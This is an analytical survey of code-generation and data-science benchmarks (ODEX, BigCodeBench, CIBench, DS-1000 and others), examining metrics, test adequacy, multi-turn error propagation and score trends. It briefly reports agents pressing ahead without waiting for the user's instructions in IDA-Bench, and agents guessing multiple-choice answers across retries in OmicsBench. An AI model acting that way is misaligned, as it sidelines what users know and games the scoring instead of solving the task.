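### Text metrics, and whether one test is enough

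The ODEX paper also compared execution-based scoring with five measures of text similarity: BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and ChrF, which compare words or characters, and CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure of the code. None of them ranked the Codex models exactly as execution did, and even where the order matched, the gaps between models differed. BLEU and ROUGE followed the pass rates better than the others. CodeBLEU scores were low nearly everywhere, and Wang and colleagues thought the measure might be unsuitable for short snippets.

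Another experiment put test cases in the prompt. A single test improved Codex-002's score considerably, and adding the rest made little further difference. One example evidently clarifies much of what the user wants, which is often unclear from a question of 14 words.

Wang and colleagues then checked the answers against one randomly chosen test instead of all of them. The scores barely changed, and they concluded that one test is enough for most questions. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because problems have only 1.8 tests on average and many have just one, so the two conditions are nearly the same. It shows that a second test seldom catches errors the first one missed, but stricter tests might catch more, as they did on MBPP, where they caught wrong answers that the original tests had missed.

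### ODEX after 2022

*StarCoder* (2023) presented an open model that beat Codex-001, CodeGen and SantaCoder by a wide margin on ODEX's open-domain problems. The model had higher overall accuracy but generally a smaller gap between open-domain and closed-domain problems, which is some evidence that the gap doesn't have to grow as models improve. However, the comparison used the older Codex-001 rather than Codex-002, which had the widest gaps.

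Others have used ODEX to test whether a model writes better code when it can look things up. ODEX suits this because many of its problems depend on knowing one particular function. *CodeScholar* (2023) ran GPT-3.5 on the 439 English problems with no help, with the name of a suitable function, and with that name plus ten examples of the function in use.

*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up by three of ODEX's four creators, tested ten models on ODEX and DS-1000 under the same conditions. Without added documents, GPT-3.5 scored 41.7% on ODEX and GPT-4o 44.6%. Codex-002's results from 2022 average 47.4% over all 945 problems, so on paper the best ODEX score fell in two years.

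A real decline is unlikely, since GPT-4o is much stronger on other coding tests. The cause is more likely the way the team ran the models. GPT-4o scored 52.7% on DS-1000 in this study, seven points below the 59.9% on Eval Arena's list. DeepSeek-Coder scored 28.0% on ODEX with 33 billion parameters but 39.2% with 7 billion, which also suggests problems with the format of the answers. Changes to the libraries since 2022 could have broken some tests as well. ODEX has no consistent series of scores for judging progress, and by 2026 researchers who wanted broad library coverage seem to have turned mostly to BigCodeBench.

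### BigCodeBench: several libraries in one task

ODEX covers many libraries but seldom combines them. Its 505 open-domain problems contain 610 library uses, about 1.2 per problem. In real scripts, the difficulty often lies in getting libraries to work together, for example when one returns dates in a format that the next cannot read.

BigCodeBench, released in 2024, tests such combinations. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (Barbero Jiménez, 2024) reports that annotators worked back and forth with GPT-4 to develop ODEX problems into BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, which use 139 libraries. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) reports 723 different function calls. Solutions average 10.0 lines, compared with 3.6 for DS-1000, according to *DataSciBench* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026).

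The drawback of this method is that a language model partly invents the BigCodeBench tasks, whereas DS-1000 problems come from people who were stuck and asked for help. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis that uses the benchmark, reprints one task in full. The function takes a list of numbers, shuffles every possible ordering of it, sums the absolute differences between neighbouring numbers in each shuffled ordering, and returns the average of these sums. The solution needs `itertools` to produce the orderings and `random` to shuffle them.

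The list 1, 2, 3 has six orderings. The differences between neighbours add up to 2 in two of them and to 3 in the other four, so without the shuffle the answer would always be 16/6, or about 2.67. With the shuffle, the answer varies between 2 and 3 from run to run. This seems to serve no purpose except to make one task use two libraries. The prompt also contradicts itself, since the description gives the default list as the numbers from 1 to 10 and the code below it sets the default to 1 and 2. This is only one of 1,140 tasks, but it shows what can happen when a task starts from the libraries instead of from somebody's problem.

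### A full docstring or a short instruction

Every task comes in two variants. BigCodeBench-Complete gives the model a structured docstring that describes the inputs, the output and any errors the function should raise, and includes an example of its use. BigCodeBench-Instruct shortens this to a brief request in ordinary language. In the shuffling task, even the Instruct prompt includes the import lines and the first line of the function, so it again shows the model which libraries to use, though it doesn't explain how they work.

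The models' average score was 8.5% lower with the short variant, as the thesis reports from the benchmark's creators, who put this down to the models' sensitivity to how much detail the instructions contain. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) lists leaderboard scores for several small open models on both variants, for the full benchmark and for its harder subset:

| Model | Full, Complete (%) | Full, Instruct (%) | Hard, Complete (%) | Hard, Instruct (%) |
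|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 48.8 | 40.4 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 43.8 | 35.5 | 15.5 | 10.1 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 31.7 | 28.5 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 25.7 | 21.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

On the full benchmark, all four models do worse with the short instruction. The harder subset doesn't show this pattern, but it has only 148 tasks, and CodeLlama-13B's apparent gain there is a difference of four tasks.

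The drop may occur because models are worse at following informal language, or because the short request leaves out facts that the tests later check. The thesis offers some evidence for the second explanation. It describes a third kind of prompt, which adds the usage examples and other details back to the short version, and the number of correct programs rose for every model and in every subject area. The new prompt also changed the layout, so the examples may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result is consistent with ODEX, where Codex-002 did better with a single test case in the prompt. Some of the points lost on Instruct are thus lost because the model has to guess unstated requirements. An analyst given a vague request has the same problem but can ask for clarification.

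### The Hard subset, the tests and the human baseline

According to Xue and colleagues, each of the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard needs more than two libraries, has a longer reference solution than average, and was solved less than half the time by the models that the benchmark's creators evaluated. The last condition partly explains low scores on the subset, because it selects tasks that were hard for the models of 2024. People, or later models with different weaknesses, might find other tasks harder.

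*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) reports that BigCodeBench has an average of 5.6 test cases per task, against 1.8 for ODEX and 1.6 for DS-1000, and a total of 854 for its Hard subset. It also cites a branch coverage of about 99%, which means that the tests run nearly every path the code can take at decision points such as "if" statements. The tests can still miss a wrong result on a path they run, depending on what they compare.

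At launch, the best models solved about 60% of the tasks on Complete and 50% on Instruct, while human performance was 97%, according to Barbero Jiménez. The human figure has become the usual point of comparison. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as evidence that BigCodeBench is far from saturated. The figure suggests that nearly all the tasks are solvable, so broken tasks alone cannot explain a gap of more than 30 points. It is less useful for measuring how far models lag behind programmers, because a programmer who can run the code, read the error message and look up a function has advantages that a model lacks in a single-turn task.

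Extra attempts make up for some of this. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) gave small Qwen2.5-Coder models 50 attempts at each BigCodeBench task. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, produced at least one correct answer for 75.6% of the tasks, and this share varied by no more than 1.5 points across models up to ten times as large. Picking out a correct answer was harder. When the choice among the 50 relied on public tests, the smallest model scored 64.7%, which is 10.9 points below that share. The gap was 5.8 points for the model with 32 billion parameters.

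So even a small model has learned enough about these libraries to solve three quarters of the tasks occasionally, but not consistently. The remaining quarter is harder to explain, because neither larger models nor 50 attempts helped much. If people can solve 97% of the tasks, these can't all be faulty. The models belong to one family and presumably learned from similar data, so they may have the same gaps. Some tasks may also have unstated requirements that people guess correctly and models don't.

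### How much of BigCodeBench is data science

The benchmark sorts its libraries into seven domains. The thesis reproduces the share of tasks that use at least one library from each:

| Domain | Examples of libraries | Share of tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | pandas, NumPy, scikit-learn, `math` | 63 |
| General | `random`, `re`, `collections` | 44 |
| Visualization | Matplotlib, seaborn | 31 |
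| System | `os`, `json`, `csv` | 30 |
| Time | `datetime`, `pytz` | 10 |
| Network | `requests`, `urllib` | 8 |
| Cryptography | `hashlib`, `base64` | 5 |

The shares add up to 191%, so the average task covers about two domains. The computation category, at 63%, is broader than data science. It includes `math`, which many programs use for a single square root, and libraries for image processing and symbolic algebra, so a task can count as computation without containing any data.

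Zhang and colleagues provide a much stricter count. They took 167 BigCodeBench tasks, about 15% of the total, for their own data-science benchmark. They wanted only high-quality prompts, so the true share of data-science tasks is somewhere between 15% and 63%. Even the tasks they chose needed rewriting to state the input data and expected output explicitly. A BigCodeBench task typically specifies a function, whereas data analysis usually begins with a file the analyst doesn't yet understand.

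A BigCodeBench score is therefore best read as a measure of general Python programming with a strong leaning towards data libraries. Barbero Jiménez notes that performance varies between domains, so two models with the same total could differ considerably on the data-science tasks.

### The cost of installing 139 libraries

Running BigCodeBench requires an environment in which all 139 libraries work together. Many depend on one another, and a version that suits one can break another. An installation error looks like a model error because both make the code fail its tests.

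This has made results hard to compare. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) used all 148 Hard tasks but left them out of its main comparison of models, which included the study's other eight benchmarks. It excluded the Hard tasks because the evaluation environment was not fully comparable across models. According to the paper, a valid analysis would require rerunning every model with the same software image, scoring program, library versions and time limits.

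Another recent result may have the same problem. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports BigCodeBench scores of 6.5% to 23.8% for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, scores 40.4% on the leaderboard even with short instructions. A different prompt, a different choice of tasks or a missing library could explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, scores from different papers can't be used to rank models, and a gap of a few points between them means very little.

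### What breadth and depth each reveal

Measuring a model's skill with one library precisely requires many problems that use it. DS-1000 has 291 pandas problems, so a pandas score has a standard error of roughly three points, or somewhat more because many of the problems are variants of one another. ODEX has 81 pandas problems, which raises the error to about five points. Thirty libraries occur only once in ODEX, so a model's score on each is either 0 or 100% and tells the reader almost nothing. Someone who works mainly in pandas and wants to choose a model learns more from the pandas part of DS-1000 than from the total score on either broader benchmark.

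A benchmark that covers many libraries can show how quickly a model's competence drops outside the familiar ones, which DS-1000 cannot measure because all seven of its libraries are popular. Wang, Asai and colleagues measured this drop with ODEX-hard, a subset of ODEX problems that use the 20 least common libraries. GPT-4o scored 52.7% on DS-1000, 44.6% on all of ODEX and 20.7% on ODEX-hard.

All the scores that the team reports for ODEX-hard are multiples of 1/29, so the subset almost certainly contains only 29 problems, of which GPT-4o solved six. Even so, all ten models did worse on ODEX-hard, where they scored between 10.3% and 27.6%, than on ODEX as a whole.

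The team also tried giving the models the correct documentation for the functions they needed. GPT-4o's scores fell slightly on DS-1000 and the full ODEX, to 51.2% and 44.2%. On ODEX-hard its score rose to 27.6%, or two more problems, and seven of the other nine models also improved while none got worse. The team argues that strong models have already memorised the common libraries and don't need the documentation. If so, DS-1000 largely measures what a model has memorised, while problems with rare libraries test whether it can read documentation and apply it.

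A few problems on each of many rare libraries can detect this weakness but cannot show how well a model uses an unfamiliar library over a longer stretch of work. Other researchers have therefore returned to testing fewer libraries in depth, choosing libraries likely to be unfamiliar to models. *Learning from Execution* (2026) uses two such benchmarks as substitutes for a company's private code. One of them, NdonnxEval, has 169 tasks for ndonnx, a library released in 2024.

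| Benchmark | Tasks | Libraries | Tests per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 7 | 1.6 |
| ODEX | 945 | 79 | 1.8 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 139 | 5.6 |
| NdonnxEval | 169 | 1 | more than 9 |

NdonnxEval tasks need more than four ndonnx functions on average. A model that has misunderstood how ndonnx represents its data will fail many tasks in a similar way, so a researcher can trace the failures to their common cause. ODEX has only one question about `texttable`, a library for printing tables as text, so a wrong answer could be due to a slip, a gap in the model's knowledge or a bad test.

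## CIBench: from single answers to working sessions

DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench all stop after one reply, but an analyst usually has more to do after getting a first result. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an expert who decides which values count as outliers only after seeing how the data are distributed. Nobody can write that instruction in advance, so a single-turn task can't include it. Single-turn tasks also leave out session state, meaning the tables and variables that earlier code created or changed. If a model filters a table wrongly in its second step, the average it computes in the sixth will be wrong even if the code for the average is right.

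Models do perform worse when a task is spread over several turns. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when the instructions arrived piece by piece. A conversation also makes the input longer, which could explain the drop by itself. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) tests this by joining the three turns of a coding task into one long prompt. Models did worse on the long prompt than on the original single-turn task, but much better than over three turns, so length explains only part of the loss.

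CIBench, released by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues in July 2024, was an early attempt to measure this kind of work in data science. It has 234 tasks and about 1,900 questions, or roughly eight per task. The model answers the questions in order with a code interpreter, which runs the model's code, returns the output and keeps the variables for the next question.

### Notebooks drafted by GPT-4

The team chose ten libraries. Six are also in DS-1000 (pandas, Matplotlib, scikit-learn, SciPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow), and the other four are seaborn for plots, LightGBM for decision-tree models, NLTK for text and OpenCV for images. GPT-4 listed 50 topics for each library. It then wrote a notebook for a given library and topic, with 10 to 15 steps ordered from easiest to hardest. Every step produced a number, structured text or a plot. In further prompts, the team told GPT-4 to shorten the steps and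 leave out function names, but give enough detail that any reasonable person's code would produce the same result.

Many of the notebooks used the Titanic passenger list or the Iris flower measurements, which are common in tutorials, so a model might have learned the answers in training. The team therefore also wrote template tasks, in which the dataset and column names can be swapped, and filled them with data that GPT-4 had generated or that others had published within the past year. Team members did the annotation themselves, checking that each step had one unambiguous result and, ideally, ran within a minute.

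960 questions came from GPT-4's notebooks and 470 from the templates. Another 470 are Chinese translations of the template questions, so there are 1,430 different questions.

One template task uses measurements of penguins. The model must first load the table and drop the rows with missing data. It then has to plot the distribution of flipper lengths, coloured by species, and after that shade the area under the lines and mark the mean with a vertical line. In the last two questions, it must plot flipper length against body mass and then add a legend. The model doesn't have to decide the direction of the analysis at any step. CIBench tests whether a model can carry out a plan over several steps, but like DS-1000, it doesn't test the expert's choice about outliers.

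### Three attempts and two modes

A model gets up to three attempts at each question. It writes some reasoning, submits code, reads the output and can then correct the code. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of attempts, most models improved notably with the second one. But the interpreter reports an error only when code fails to run. Code that averages the wrong column runs without an error, so the model has no particular reason to try again.

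Each model does the tasks in two modes. In end-to-end mode, it builds on its own earlier code, including any mistakes. In oracle mode, the evaluators supply the correct code, so each new question builds on correct work. According to the paper's introduction, they do this only after the model fails, but the paper's diagram of the two modes shows a history made up of reference answers. The procedure in the diagram resembles the one for DSP, where the model saw the correct solutions to all earlier problems in a notebook.

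The choice of mode could change a model's score considerably. Suppose a task has 12 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model gets any step right 90% of the time if all the earlier steps were right. It would get all 12 right about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). CIBench scores each question separately, so the model's score would be higher. It would get the first step right 90% of the time, the second 81% and the twelfth 28%, for an average of 54% across all 12 steps. In oracle mode, the same model would score 90%.

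Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation around and asked how long a chain a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing the whole chain drops below s after about

ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With s set at one half, a model that is right 90% of the time gets through about 7 steps, and one that is right 99% of the time gets through about 69. A gain of nine points on a single-turn test could therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of session that a model can handle.

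The formula assumes that the success rate stays constant, that steps fail independently and that the model never corrects an error. Retries make real sessions easier than the formula implies, but some models get worse as a session goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, then planted wrong answers in the history and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The chat models of 2024 had no such training, so oracle mode may have helped them both by repairing the variables and by removing their own errors from the context.

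### The five metrics

Two of CIBench's metrics measure the process. Tool call rate is how often the model calls the interpreter when told to, and executable rate is how often its code runs without an error. The other three measure the results: numeric accuracy for numbers, a text score for structured text and a visualisation score for plots.

Of the 1,900 questions, 504 have a number as their answer, 116 have text and 788 have a plot. For the remaining 492, about a quarter, the code only has to run. Their results go unchecked mostly, it seems, because no single correct output exists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not work well for tasks that involve randomness or training a neural network.

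The text score uses ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference text that was developed for automatic summarization. One common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference output is "Adelie 146 Chinstrap 68 Gentoo 119". A model that sorts the penguin species by count prints "Adelie 146 Gentoo 119 Chinstrap 68", which is correct but scores only 0.67 because four of the six items are in a shared order. Another model keeps the reference order but miscounts the Gentoo penguins as 124, and it scores 0.83 because five of the six items match. The wrong answer scores higher than the correct one, the same fault that BLEU had with code.

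The fault is worse for longer answers. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) scored descriptive answers about tables with both ROUGE-L and a language model as judge. The paper's own system, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 23.4 on ROUGE-L, while the judge accepted 76.5% of its answers. CIBench's text outputs are shorter and more rigid, and GPT-4 scores about 80 on them, so the fault probably affects them less.

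CIBench scores plots by structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small patches. A correct chart loses points if it has a different colour scheme or puts the legend in another corner. A wrong chart can gain points because most of a typical chart is blank background, which matches whatever the data are. DS-1000 avoids much of this by inspecting the plot object for the requested features. CIBench's reference images may also be flawed. In the penguin task, which the paper presents as a successful example, the code tries to add a legend, but Matplotlib warns that it found nothing to put in it. If the reference image came from this code, a model that drew a proper legend would lose points.

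To defend the measure, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, rate a subset of the plots from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated strongly with structural similarity, which gives some support for using the measure to compare models. But code that crashes produces no plot and scores badly on any measure, which could account for much of the correlation. The researchers also told GPT-4V to reward attractive plots, so its ratings did not reflect correctness alone.

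### What the models scored

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models. The overall score averages the three result metrics over both modes. The table gives a selection, with the end-to-end score first in each pair and the oracle score second.

| Model | Numeric | Text | Plots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 77.8 / 77.5 | 78.9 / 81.6 | 64.0 / 73.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1 / 81.7 | 79.0 / 79.7 | 61.1 / 71.6 | 74.5 |
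| Llama-3-70B | 64.9 / 72.9 | 55.7 / 74.2 | 63.6 / 62.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 83.7 | 54.6 / 61.4 | 64.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | 52.6 / 48.1 | 64.6 / 44.3 | 51.8 / 42.9 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16.0 / 33.0 | 17.4 / 56.7 | 30.8 / 48.5 | 33.7 |

Two of the three components of GPT-4's 75.5 average are similarity scores, so the average does not mean that GPT-4 got three quarters of the questions right. It is unclear whether even a perfect analyst would score close to 100, because the analyst would also have to match the reference's colours and layout.

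The average also gives the text score far too much weight, because text makes up 6% of the questions but a third of the result. Meta's Llama-3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B but scores only 1.1 points higher, because the smaller model did much better on text. On numbers and plots alone, the larger model leads by about eight points.

Oddly, GPT-4's numeric accuracy was 77.8% when it had to build on its own earlier answers, including the wrong ones, and 77.5% when it was given a correct history. The difference amounts to one or two questions. If each of the roughly eight questions in a task depended on a correct answer to the one before, a model that got 77.5% right with a correct history would average only about 37% without one. The questions evidently don't depend on each other that closely. In the penguin task, every later question needs the cleaned table from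 the first, but a bad histogram doesn't change that table, so it doesn't affect the next plot. Since plots are the most common kind of question, many of the mistakes in CIBench don't affect later answers.

GPT-4o's numeric accuracy rose 7.6 points in oracle mode, so errors carried over from earlier steps probably still lower strong models' scores. Both models gained about ten points on plots, but part of that gain may come from copying the colours and layout in the reference code, which raises structural similarity, rather than from inheriting fewer errors.

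The weaker models' gains are also ambiguous. DeepSeek-7B's text score more than tripled in oracle mode, but its tool call rate also rose from 62.9% to 93.8%, so it apparently learned how to call the interpreter from the correct code in its history. Zhang and colleagues compare oracle mode to giving a model worked examples, and take the gains as a sign that models do better with human help. But a human helper would rarely supply flawless code for every failed step. InternLM2-7B did worse on all three result metrics in oracle mode, perhaps because it lost track of variables in code it had not written.

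The team also compared scores by number of steps. Llama-3-70B scored 62.3 on tasks of up to two steps, 67.1 on those of two to four, and 42.0 on longer ones. Most models' scores fell similarly on the longest group. Accumulated errors may be partly responsible, but GPT-4 was told to put the hardest steps last, so the later questions would be harder even if every earlier answer were correct.

### What CIBench adds to older tests

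Across models, CIBench scores correlate with scores on six older benchmarks, with all coefficients above 0.7. The six include HumanEval and MBPP for code, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. The correlations with HumanEval and GSM8K are among the highest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning and coding would raise a model's CIBench score.

That is plausible, but the correlations also cast doubt on whether CIBench measures something new. Anyone who wanted a rough ranking of these 24 models could have got much of it from HumanEval's short puzzles. The models range from Llama-2-7B, with an average of 19.4, to GPT-4, and over such a wide range almost any two tests of ability will produce similar rankings. Among models of similar strength, the rankings may no longer agree. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests general software work in conversations, shows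 this for four leading coding agents. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in the first turn, while GPT-6-Astra was last of the four through the third turn and first by the eighth. The four finished within six points of each other, but these are the models a buyer has to choose between.

CIBench is more useful for finding where a model fails. Open models did well on mathematics and statistics with SciPy and badly on building predictive models. The team also sorted GPT-4's errors by hand into faulty reasoning (40.4%), failure to follow instructions (31.9%), basic coding errors (23.4%) and hallucination (4.3%). These percentages fit a sample of just 47 errors. One printed example of hallucination is a LightGBM call with the argument `early_stopping_rounds`, which the installed version, 4.1.0, rejects. Older versions accepted it, so the model used an outdated argument rather than an invented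 one.

Researchers seem to have made little use of CIBench since. Its code repository, OpenCompass' *CIBench* (2024), had ten stars on GitHub in early 2025 and had received no new code since July 2024. OpenCompass, the evaluation platform on which the benchmark runs, included it in the agent category of its August 2024 leaderboard. But according to OpenCompass' *CompassBench 介绍*, an introduction to that leaderboard, the real test questions differed from the public ones, so those results would not be comparable with the paper's. No CIBench scores for models of 2025 or 2026 appear to have been published, so it is unknown how far the best models have moved beyond 75.5.

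### Other ways to handle a mistake

Benchmarks built from linked questions differ mainly in what happens after a wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Year | Sessions | Questions | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEval-Kaggle | 2024 | 31 | 396 | Session reset to the correct state by default |
| CIBench | 2024 | 234 | about 1,900 | Error stays, or correct code replaces it |
| LongDS | 2026 | 68 | 2,225 | Error stays |
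| OmicsBench | 2026 | 97 | 662 | Error stays, or the model hears that it failed and retries |

*Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DSEval a few months before CIBench came out. DSEval checks the session as well as the answer. In one of the paper's examples, four agents got the same question about a table of populations, and one changed the original data while working out its answer. CIBench would detect such a change only if it made a later answer wrong. According to the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), silent changes to the session account for up to 27% of failures in DSEval, even where the final output was correct.

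IDA-Bench replaces the fixed list of questions with a simulated user, a language model that gives instructions step by step and can object when the agent goes wrong. Li and colleagues score only the final predictions. The best three models matched the human result on 10 of the 25 tasks. Some failures had little to do with analysis, and a test with a fixed script can't detect them. Claude 3.7 often pressed ahead without waiting for instructions and so missed what the user knew about the data, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept asking for confirmation.

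The clearest evidence about errors that carry over between turns comes from *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), whose sessions average 33 turns and contain questions that depend on each other. A request may change a definition for one turn only, or return to a version of the analysis from a dozen turns before. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.5% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a session. Part of that fall reflects harder questions, since later requests draw on more earlier results. But when the team sorted the wrong answers by cause, the largest group came from turns where the model's current step was right but an earlier mistake had spoiled the result. *StateGuard* (2026) points out that correcting one early error can therefore fix several later answers.

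To see whether starting afresh would help, Xu and colleagues cleared the model's variables once during each session, which forced it to rebuild them from the conversation. Sessions that had been going badly improved slightly, but those that had been going well got much worse.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) offers a cleaner version of CIBench's two modes, using analyses from published biology studies. In one mode, the agent gets no feedback. In the other, it learns when an answer has failed and has up to three attempts, but it never sees the solution, so it can't pick up the reference's format or style. Feedback raised the score of the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, from 0.57 to 0.67, and every other agent gained between 0.09 and 0.13. Even with three attempts, agents reached the pass mark of 0.7 on only 22 to 34% of the questions analysed. That count excludes multiple-choice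 questions, because agents tended to use their retries to guess until they hit the right option.

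## How fast scores rose, and what counts as saturation

Researchers often describe the coding benchmarks of the early 2020s as saturated. Michels and colleagues, for example, find that models have saturated the early ones but still perform unevenly across tasks. There are too few published results to tell whether the four data-science benchmarks are saturated. The highest scores range from about 47% to 76%, but most come from models from 2024 or earlier.

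### DS-1000, 2022 to 2025

Codex-002 scores 38.6% on Eval Arena's list without the insertion format. The top score then rose to 51.0% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and to 59.9% with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a gain of 21 points in about two years. The list contains no model from after 2024. Wizwand's *Code Generation on DS-1000*, a page that collects published results, has one higher and more recent score, 69.9% from June 2025, for the open Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 combined with a method called EG-CFG.

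| Model | Version | Conditions | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-002 | 2022 | Original benchmark, insertion | 43.3 | Lai and colleagues |
| Codex-002 | 2022 | Simplified benchmark | 38.6 | Eval Arena |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | Simplified benchmark | 51.0 | Eval Arena |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | Simplified benchmark | 54.0 | Eval Arena |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Simplified benchmark | 54.3 | Eval Arena |
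| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Simplified benchmark | 59.9 | Eval Arena |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | With EG-CFG | 69.9 | Wizwand |

How much models improved between 2023 and 2024 depends on which list of scores you use. Wizwand lists GPT-4 at 60.2%, slightly above GPT-4o, which would mean no progress. Its scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models match Eval Arena's to the decimal, so the GPT-4 figure probably comes from a different study with a different prompt or version of the benchmark.

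Other entries are almost certainly too low. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model in early 2024, scores 21.6% on Eval Arena's list, while StarCoder2-3B, an open model small enough for a laptop, scores 27.3%. The likely cause is the form of the answers, as with the instruction-trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2, so each score is best read as a minimum.

Small models improved quickly too. WaveCoder-Ultra, with 6.7 billion parameters, scores 46.0%, well above Codex-002, the best public code model two years earlier.

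### How EG-CFG reached 69.9%

The 69.9% is probably not an ordinary pass@1 score. Lavon, Katz and Wolf (2025), in *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation*, designed EG-CFG to imitate programmers who run unfinished code to see what it does. Before each new line, the model drafts three possible continuations of two to eight lines. The system cuts each draft back to a part that can run and executes it on the task's test cases. It records which lines ran, what values the variables took and what errors occurred, and adds these records to the prompt. It then chooses each token w of the new line by combining two sets of probabilities:

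log P(w) = log P₀(w) + γ [log P₁(w) − log P₀(w)]

P₀ comes from the prompt without the records, and P₁ comes from the prompt with them. The records have no effect when γ is 0, and the system exaggerates their effect when γ is 3.

On general coding benchmarks such as MBPP, Lavon and colleagues tried six temperatures, four draft lengths, two prompts and four values of γ, for up to 192 attempts per task, and stopped at the first correct solution. The method therefore uses test cases both to guide the model and to pick the answer. If the DS-1000 run worked the same way, its 69.9% is more comparable to a pass@k score for a large k than to GPT-4o's 59.9%.

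The starting score is also oddly low. Wizwand lists DeepSeek-V3 alone at 38.9%, while Eval Arena lists the older DeepSeek-V2.5 at 51.2%. Some of the 31 points that EG-CFG added may come from repairing badly formatted answers, since running the code exposes such errors immediately.

The next-best result on Wizwand's list is 68%, for GPT-4 with a method called CONLINE. Another method, SelfEvolve, raised GPT-3.5 to 57.1%, almost level with GPT-4o, although GPT-3.5 alone is no better than Codex-002 on Eval Arena's list. The highest DS-1000 scores thus come from elaborate methods applied to fairly old models. No model on either list exceeds 60.2% without such a method.

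### BigCodeBench, ODEX and CIBench

The few ODEX and CIBench results do not form a series over time. The highest scores are Codex-002's average of 47.4% on ODEX and GPT-4's 75.5 on CIBench.

BigCodeBench has a longer record, starting at about 60% with the full docstring in 2024. Attention then moved to the Hard subset of 148 tasks. *Conv-to-Bench* reproduces official leaderboard scores for two small commercial models from 2025, both of which have leaderboard results only on the Hard tasks. GPT-4.1 nano solved 31.8% with the docstring and 28.4% with the instruction, while Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 33.8% and 23.6%.

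In May 2026, LM Market Cap, a website that gathers benchmark scores, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first among 42 models on the Hard subset. The fourth-place model scored 51.1%, far below the human score of 97%. However, the human score is for the full benchmark, and LM Market Cap lists no human baseline for the Hard tasks.

With only 148 tasks, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of almost six points. The scores alone therefore can't show whether the fourth-place model is better than the one in 21st place, which scored 40.6%.

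The scores may not all have been measured the same way. A model that answers each of the 148 tasks once can score 50.7% (75 right) or 51.4% (76 right), but not 51.1%. Some of the higher scores may be averages over several runs, while most of the lower ones are consistent with a single run.

### The pace on HumanEval and SWE-bench

HumanEval is an example of a saturated benchmark. Codex solved 28.8% of its 164 problems in 2021. The comparison table in Lavon and colleagues' paper lists GPT-4 at 67.7% and DeepSeek-V3 at 82.9% without special methods. By mid-2025, several systems using methods that test and revise the code had reached 95% or more. The best, which used GPT-4o, scored 98.2%, and the next two scored 96.95%, a difference of two problems.

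SWE-bench scores started lower and rose faster. Each task is a real issue in an open-source Python project, which the model has to fix by changing the project's code. The 2023 paper that introduced the benchmark reported 1.96% for the best model on the original 2,294 tasks. Most later scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked, so the early and late scores cover different sets of tasks. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on Verified in June 2026.

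Some of the Verified tasks involve data-science libraries. The software developer Simon Willison counted 34 from Matplotlib, 32 from scikit-learn and 22 from xarray, a library for labelled arrays. But in these tasks the model repairs the library instead of using it to analyse data.

DS-1000 scores rose more slowly than HumanEval scores at a comparable stage. Models closed 55% of the gap between the first HumanEval score and 100% in about two years, from Codex to GPT-4. On DS-1000, they closed 35% of the equivalent gap, also in about two years, from Codex-002 to GPT-4o. One reason may be that Lai and colleagues favoured problems that looked hard for models.

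### Missing scores are not a ceiling

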